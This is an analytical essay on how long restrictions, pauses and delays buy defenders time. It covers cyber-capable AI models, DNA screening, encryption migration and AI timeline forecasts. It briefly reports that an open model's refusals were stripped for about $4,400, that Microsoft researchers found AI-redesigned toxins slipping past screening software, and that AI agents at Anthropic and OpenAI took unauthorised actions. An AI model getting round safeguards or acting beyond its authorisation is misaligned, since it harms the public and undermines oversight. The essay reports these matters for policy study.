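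Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose roughly 10% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost time finding a way back to ChatGPT and then carried on as before.

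The Italian case is good evidence that people adapt to a ban within days. It offers little evidence on whether they switch to open models, because the study did not measure this and open models were far weaker than ChatGPT at the time. Fable 5's users also could not have regained access through a VPN, as the Italians did, because Anthropic had turned the model off everywhere rather than in one country.

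### When switching cancels the benefit

Switching to an open model defeats a restriction when an attacker can do the same damage with that model. Until late August, open models were good enough for simple break-ins but not for the hardest exploits. An attacker who wanted Mythos Preview's help exploiting a browser in May would have gained little by switching. GLM-5.3 largely removed that limitation, so restricting a Mythos-class model now inconveniences defenders and denies attackers little beyond help with long attacks on whole networks.

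Saxe's proposal goes further, since it would replace the restriction from the start with a monitored general release. The worked model can show what this would require. Suppose a comparable open-weight model still arrives after W months. Until then, attackers do a fraction s of the harm they could do with an unmonitored model, while defenders remove flaws at a rate q:

total harm = k·V₀ · [s·(1 − e^(−qW))/q + e^(−qW)/c]

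A five-month restriction with quick repair (r and c both 0.10) cuts harm by 39% compared with an immediate open release. If monitoring stops 90% of the harm (s = 0.1), a general release does as well as the restriction once repairs are 13% faster than under the restriction (q = 0.113). If monitoring stops only half of the harm, repairs have to be 66% faster.

Wider access might well produce a 13% improvement among hospitals and smaller companies, whose own software Glasswing's partners never examined. It would probably do much less for volunteer projects, whose maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. Strict safeguards lower s, but they also lower q if they refuse people like Hugging Face's investigators. Fable 5 sends suspicious cyber requests to a weaker model, so its general release gave most defenders only part of what Saxe is asking for.

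### Keeping defenders on monitored models

Vetted access can relax the safeguards for people with a good reason to ask, but they need to sign up in advance because a team responding to a break-in can't wait for an identity check. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now accept applications from security teams, which should make Hugging Face's difficulty less common. Neither program helps an organisation unwilling to send stolen credentials to another company's servers.

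Safeguards built into open models have worked badly so far. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. That cost may deter a casual user, but not a criminal group that expects to earn more from one victim.

The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American laboratories from competition law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Ordinary companies such as Airbnb could then use an American model for customer support, and if the tests excluded models with dangerous hacking skills, the releases need not shorten the time that restrictions buy. Saxe would accept more risk. He concedes that stronger American open models would also help attackers, but thinks it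 more dangerous for Chinese-controlled models to run commands on much of the democratic world's servers.

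## Biology and cryptography, where defences take years to build

Even in software, where a fix can reach users over the internet, volunteers repaired fewer than half of the reported open-source flaws within a year. Defences against biological attack and broken encryption can involve laws, factories, buildings or equipment in almost every country. Five months, or even two years, may be enough for only a small part of that work.

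### How DNA suppliers repaired their screening software

Most laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA order it from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify that the customer is legitimate. Screening orders is a useful way to stop an attack because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used open-source AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin. They were testing whether DNA suppliers' screening software would recognise thousands of altered versions that might still work like the original. The software missed most of them. Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% of the versions got past the screening at two large suppliers.

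Horvitz had planned to present the result at a workshop on AI and biosecurity. A White House biosecurity official there advised him against distributing the paper, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The team told suppliers, software makers and government agencies in confidence, as security researchers do with a zero-day.

| Date | Months since discovery | Event |
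|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | Microsoft finds the weakness |
| One to two weeks later | Under 1 | The main screening programs have a first patch |
| July 2024 | 9 | The team tells suppliers worldwide and directs them to the updated software |
| December 2024 | 14 | A preprint appears without the most sensitive details |
| October 2025 | 24 | *Science* publishes the paper, with restricted access to some data |

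The first patch covered only ricin. To test whether it worked more generally, the team made redesigned versions of 72 proteins, 62 toxins and ten viral proteins, and used software to predict which versions would probably still function. Before the update, one screening program missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to the *Science* news story *Made-to-order bioweapons?*. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work, as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

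The 97% is an average across programs, while the 75% describes one program, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the improvement. Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so it is unclear how many would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study with harmless stand-in proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to hide a protein from the updated software while keeping it working. The weakness that the patch fixed may therefore have been less serious than the first test implied.

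This repair was unusually quick because a few programs do much of the world's screening and the industry's main association has just over 40 members in ten countries. The team could reach most of the people who mattered in one meeting, whereas Anthropic had to report flaws to 680 separate software projects.

Deciding what to publish took much longer than the repair. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out how to release it. Some experts wanted full disclosure so that people could build defences, while others wanted none. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce.

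The compromise puts the sensitive material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, reviews each request. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants must give their identity, affiliation and purpose and sign an agreement. The terms allow for declassification once the risk subsides, unlike those of Project Glasswing.

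This restriction applied to a discovery rather than a model. The design tools were already free to download, so attackers could have found the same weakness at any time in those two years, and the team could not control how long its head start lasted. The case shows that defenders can use a head start in biology well when the defence is software, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds of defence.

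The repair will not last indefinitely. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the patched programs on much shorter pieces of DNA, from 200 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) down to 25. Two of the four programs did well without changes down to about 50 nucleotides, the shortest length the new US rules cover, and the other two improved after upgrades. But the team expects this kind of screening to fail if AI learns to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, and no replacement is ready. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience would like the original exercise repeated every six months.

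### Making every supplier screen

Even good screening software doesn't work if a supplier doesn't use it properly. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry association.

Researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the first US federal guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA came out in 2010 as voluntary advice, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. The requirement was planned to start in April 2025, with a stricter stage in October 2026, according to *A risk-based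 framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days.

The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that a federal agency has verified. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that such software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

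These rules are stronger than the old ones, but they apply only to people who take federal research money, and an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens does not use any. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 to cover all suppliers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting such a law, alongside DNA manufacturers (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to pass one early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that hopeful schedule, the rules would not be ready until about two years after Cotton introduced his bill.

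Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. EU laws of this size often take well over a year to pass, and companies then get more time to comply.

Partial coverage also helps less here than in software. Fixing half of a company's software flaws leaves attackers with half as many to use, roughly as the worked model assumes, but if half of the world's DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined attacker can look for one that doesn't. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), the funder Sentinel Bio therefore aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for outsiders to be unable to tell which of the rest might let an order through. It also says it knows of nobody working full time on securing benchtop machines.

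### Vaccines, masks and indoor air

Screening is meant to prevent an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026 by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, gives readiness, response and recovery as much attention as prevention, and much of the work on those three takes longer.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 endorsed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was very fast by historical standards, yet by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

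The 100-day timetable for a vaccine starts when scientists have the virus, but a five-month restriction would probably start before any new virus exists, so it can't be assumed to leave time for that work. Governments can use the window to prepare by testing prototype vaccines against the main virus families, keeping factories ready and agreeing how to run trials. These programmes take several years, and most of them don't need a restricted AI model to begin.

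Masks are simpler because factories already make them. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 1% of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require. A government that ordered early could probably make up much of such a shortfall in a year if other countries weren't competing for the same supply.

Improving indoor air takes longer. ASHRAE, an American society of building engineers, wrote a standard for reducing airborne infection in about six months in 2023. But applying it means inspecting and often refitting the ventilation of millions of buildings, and the standard is voluntary unless a government adopts it. Portable filters can be installed in hospital wards and classrooms much sooner.

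The table compares these defences with three possible windows, counting from the decision to start. The entries for masks and air are rough judgements.

| Defence | Time needed | 5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patch to screening software | 1–2 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broader patch, tested and shared with suppliers | 9–10 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| US screening rules for federally funded buyers | 29 months from the presidential order to full effect | No | No | No |
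| Binding rules for all US suppliers | At least 2 years from the first 2026 bill | No | No | Unlikely |
| Vaccine for a virus already identified | 326 days for COVID-19; the goal is 100 | Only if the goal is met | Authorised, but with few doses | More than half the world reached, as with COVID-19 |
| Larger mask stockpile | Months to 2 years | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Cleaner indoor air | Many years for most buildings | Portable filters | Some hospitals | Priority buildings |

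A five-month restriction allows time for little more than the first patch, some purchases and the early paperwork. Twelve months would have been enough for the whole screening repair. Most of the defences that depend on legislation or construction take more than 24 months, although a restriction could still help if it began when they were nearly finished. For example, a model withheld until October 2027 would reach the public after the US screening rules took full effect.

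### What open-weight models can do in biology

The length of a window is much less certain in biology than in cyber. SaferAI estimates a few months for GLM-5.2, but there are few other public tests of open-weight models' biological skills. For comparison, NTI notes that an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's specialised model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, appeared after six months.

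Researchers also disagree about how much a chatbot helps someone with no training. MedBound Times reports on two recent studies. In one, Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that novices did much better on computer-based biology tasks when they had language models. In the other, a randomised trial, 153 novices did practical laboratory work, and those with language models were no more likely to complete the full set of tasks than those with only the internet.

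The two results are consistent if models explain biology better than they teach people to handle equipment. The laboratory trial's result is reassuring, but the trial took place in the summer of 2025, and its participants used closed models that are weaker than this year's best open-weight models.

Sentinel Bio warned in November that AI agents may have made many screening protocols inadequate without further patches, and linked to SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a closed model. In other fields, open models have trailed closed ones by four to ten months. If the same lag applies here, an open model should match GPT-6 Astra before the US rules take full effect.

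### Filtering the training data

A developer could publish a model's weights without cutting short the time available to build biological defences if the model had never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on topics that could help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering out those documents increased the computation required by less than 1%.

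The filtered models did poorly on questions about those topics but as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated ones. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times as much as models withstood under earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

This is promising, but it is hard to say how many months of delay it would buy. Running 300 million tokens through a model of that size takes little compute, so the delay would come from collecting the right material and knowing how to use it. That may stop a novice permanently but hardly slow an expert. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. The models in the study were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and their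 results don't rule out that a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

The larger obstacle is that filtering depends on each developer choosing to do it. If three companies filter and a fourth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, the window closes when that model is released. Filtering is still one of the few measures that could lengthen a window without withholding a model's other uses. It suits biology better than hacking, because a model trained without the literature on dangerous pathogens is still useful to nearly everyone, whereas the knowledge needed to exploit software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

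### Replacing the world's encryption

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies did not describe the discoveries and saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that large technology companies joined the call.

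In cryptography, too, the restriction is on a discovery, and the defence already exists. The US standards agency NIST began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024. The remaining work is to find and replace the old methods wherever they are used, including in bank terminals, satellites and medical devices.

Governments had planned to take about a decade to replace today's main public-key methods. In November 2024, NIST proposed ending their use by 2035. Under Britain's schedule, published in March 2025, organisations should finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. The EU aims to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030.

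If a country replaced the same share of its remaining vulnerable systems each month from now, and reached 90% by the end of 2035, it would have replaced about 10% after five months, 23% after a year and 40% after two years. It could do better by starting with the most important systems, and central updates help a great deal. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum methods protected over half of the human traffic it handled, about a year and a half after Chrome turned them on by default. Equipment that somebody has to update in person or replace will take much longer.

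Encryption also poses a problem that software flaws do not, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method for breaking them becomes available. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already recording messages. A later upgrade can't protect what they have recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years and switching takes y years, some of it will be exposed if attackers become able to break the old method in fewer than x + y years. A hospital that needs five years to switch and must keep records private for ten is safe only if the break is at least 15 years away. Withholding a discovery for two years delays the break by two years at most.

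The companies also cannot be sure they have two years. An open-weight model as capable as the ones behind these discoveries might make them again, and people will search harder now that they know something is there. October's PHP flaw showed that even a vague warning can help people find a vulnerability. The NSA's guidance names several unapproved encryption methods for operators to remove, including some widely used to secure websites, though it is unclear whether those are the ones affected. Officials had to give some clue because nobody can replace a system across an entire economy in secret.

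Hurrying is also risky. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the two main US standards rely on the same family of mathematics, and that the alternative for exchanging keys is unfinished. NIST chose that alternative in March 2025 and expected to finish the standard in 2027. An organisation that moves now might have to migrate again if somebody finds a serious weakness in the shared mathematics, unless it builds its systems to swap methods without replacing the equipment.

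## Forecasts and models of how much time a pause gains

Anyone planning a repair, whether to a browser or to a country's encryption, has to guess when others will have the same capability. In spring 2026, several people made that guess about Claude Mythos Preview, and most of those guesses can now be checked. Estimates of how much time a pause in AI development would gain are harder to check because they come from models of events that have not happened yet.

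### Predictions of when rivals would catch up

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI arguably had such a model already, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. The forecast may still prove right as worded, since two companies are not "many", but one comparable open-weight model is enough to end the window. A hospital that joined Project Glasswing in June and counted on six months of quick repair (r = 0.10) would have expected to cut later harm by 45%, but the actual window allowed only 25%.

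*Mythos and "New Sages Unrivalled"* (2026), an essay posted on 15 April, predicted that American rivals would catch up much sooner, with two or three US companies having the capability within about six weeks, if they didn't already. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on general sale by the end of April. The essay also predicted that China would follow after "perhaps not much time at all", which is too vague to score.

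Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. That estimate looks badly wrong if GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, as the UK's AI Security Institute found. The estimate looks more plausible on Epoch AI's cyber index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 only two or three, a gap of roughly four months of ordinary progress. Some of the disagreement comes from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Glasswing's partners received.

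Forecasts about China raise the same difficulty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) in April that leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind, and that open models might eventually be more dangerous than Mythos. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate with Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. Kimi K3 is poor evidence against his estimate, because it was far weaker at hacking than at general work. GLM-5.3 is better evidence, but only if it equalled Mythos Preview. If it was six or seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, both Bengio's and Amodei's estimates were about right.

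The table converts each estimate into a date. For the estimates of a lag, it counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

| Source, 2026 | Estimate | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mythos and "New Sages Unrivalled"*, April | 2–3 US companies within about six weeks | Late May | Two by 30 April |
| Goldstein, April | OpenAI about six months behind | October | GPT-5.5 by 30 April, if comparable |
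| Bengio, April | China about six months behind | October | GLM-5.3 in late August, if comparable |
| Amodei, May | China 6–12 months behind in cyber | October 2026 to April 2027 | GLM-5.3 in late August, if comparable |
| Anthropic, June | Many other companies within 6–12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 | At least one, arguably two, by August; "many" still undecided |

When these forecasts were wrong, they overestimated how long rivals would take to catch up. That is a weak reason to plan for the early end of a range, because all five forecasts concern the same model and the forecasters had probably read each other's work. They disagreed more about what would count as catching up than about how fast rivals were moving.

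### What Anthropic announced in November

The restrictions described so far limit who can use a finished model. By the autumn, AI companies were also slowing the development of new ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after their AI agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

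Amodei announced two further measures on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.
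- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

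### The model behind the estimate

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how the group simulates AI progress. Capability depends on the computing power used in training and on the efficiency of the software. Software improves through research, which has three main inputs:

- computing power for experiments
- coding labour, from people and from AI
- research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them

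Better AI supplies more coding labour and better research taste, so AI progress speeds up further progress. In most of the group's simulations, software improvements contribute more to AI progress than extra computing power.

The forecasters also have to decide how capable an AI must be to take over a company's coding. At first they extrapolated from the length of the programming tasks AI could complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and how much AI already speeds up their programmers.

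A new estimate from METR changed the forecast much more. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development.

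### Why six weeks shrink to a few days

Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods with the models they already have, so the training run that starts in January will benefit from six more weeks of research. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls these accumulated improvements an algorithmic overhang, and therefore prefers to delay using a new model rather than training it. Anthropic mainly loses the extra help that the next model would have given its researchers during those six weeks.

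A formula much simpler than the group's model shows the effect. If D is the length of the delay, v₀ the speed of research with today's models and v₁ the speed with the next one, then:

time lost = D · (1 − v₀/v₁)

Suppose today's models make research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next model would raise that to 1.8. Delaying the next model by 42 days then sets research back 2.3 days. If the next model would raise the speed to 2.5, the same delay sets research back 13 days. If all research stopped during the delay, the setback would be the full 42 days.

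The result depends most on whether research continues and how much the next model would have helped. It also depends on what happens to the chips reserved for pretraining. Using them for experiments may speed up research and make the loss even smaller.

Only some of the inputs to the group's model come from data, and the rest are what its creators call intuitive guesses. Its results for the period after AI takes over research depend heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves relative to how fast new ideas become harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, trusts the model less for that period than for predicting when that period will begin.

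The forecast dates have also moved a lot. The group's early-2025 model put the full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and its December 2025 model moved that to about 2032. The November 2026 update brought the automation of all AI research, a harder milestone, forward to 2027. Earlier, in February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used a simplified version of the group's model with deliberately cautious assumptions and arrived at late 2032.

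An estimate of a delay may be more reliable than these dates, because it compares two runs of the same model and many errors affect both equally. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. It seems safer to conclude that the delay is between a few days and two weeks than to rely on the exact median.

### Why a 14-day wait gains more

In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the one-time, six-week training delay, provided that Anthropic maintains the wait. The wait applies to every new model, so it repeatedly slows AI's improvement of AI. Amodei has proposed that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to extend the estimates to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task.

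| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
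| 60–90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock explain that even these gains are limited because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days if the wait is 14 days long, but by only 2.1 days if it is 60 days long. If the ratio stayed at 2.1, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of almost six months.

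*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a delay before deployment with a cap on the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the delay would matter more later.

### The case for a delay that gains only days

The pause delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, but Anthropic has the whole six weeks to do safety work before it trains its next model. Weight security is a good use of that time because it has to be in place before there are weights to steal. The benefit is smaller if the same people would have done that work during training anyway.

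The delay also sets a precedent. According to Fortune (2026), a commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI welcomed the earlier pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Amodei says Anthropic has now done that. He expects such examples to spread because recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular practice tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

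Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, makes a more ambitious case for unilateral pauses in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander, who opposes them. A company would stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Companies might instead promise to pause if others do, but Irving points out that they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

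OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to exceed common limits until they can understand and monitor AI better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider the proposal worthwhile but weaker than other ways to slow down, partly because a developer could game the measure.

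*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing frontier development in the US might also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. To the extent that this is true, a delay would shorten the US lead by less than the length of the delay.

### The case against

Lifland supports Anthropic's measures but thinks they fall far short. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near a cliff in thick fog. Häggström supposes that six more generations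 of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

Some people doubt that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent this time on post-training anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but the independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to check. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic itself says a coordinated pause would need credible proof that the leading laboratories had slowed.

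Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the precedent, which is for Anthropic to stay in front so that others will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and considers even those practices "woefully inadequate".

The training delay has little direct value for defenders repairing software. In the worked model, three extra days of quick repair cut total harm by about 1%. The delay is worth much more if it prevents a theft of the weights or persuades other companies to slow down, but the AI Futures Project's estimate includes neither effect.

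### What an extra year or two would be worth

In September, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Both are individual judgements, and it is unclear whether anyone has surveyed experts on the question.

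Surveys about when AI will reach certain abilities suggest that answers to a survey about delay would depend heavily on its wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. A useful survey would also have to specify what people do with the extra time. An expert who assumes that companies would spend a two-year delay on security and alignment could reasonably value it far more than one who assumes they would spend it preparing a larger training run.
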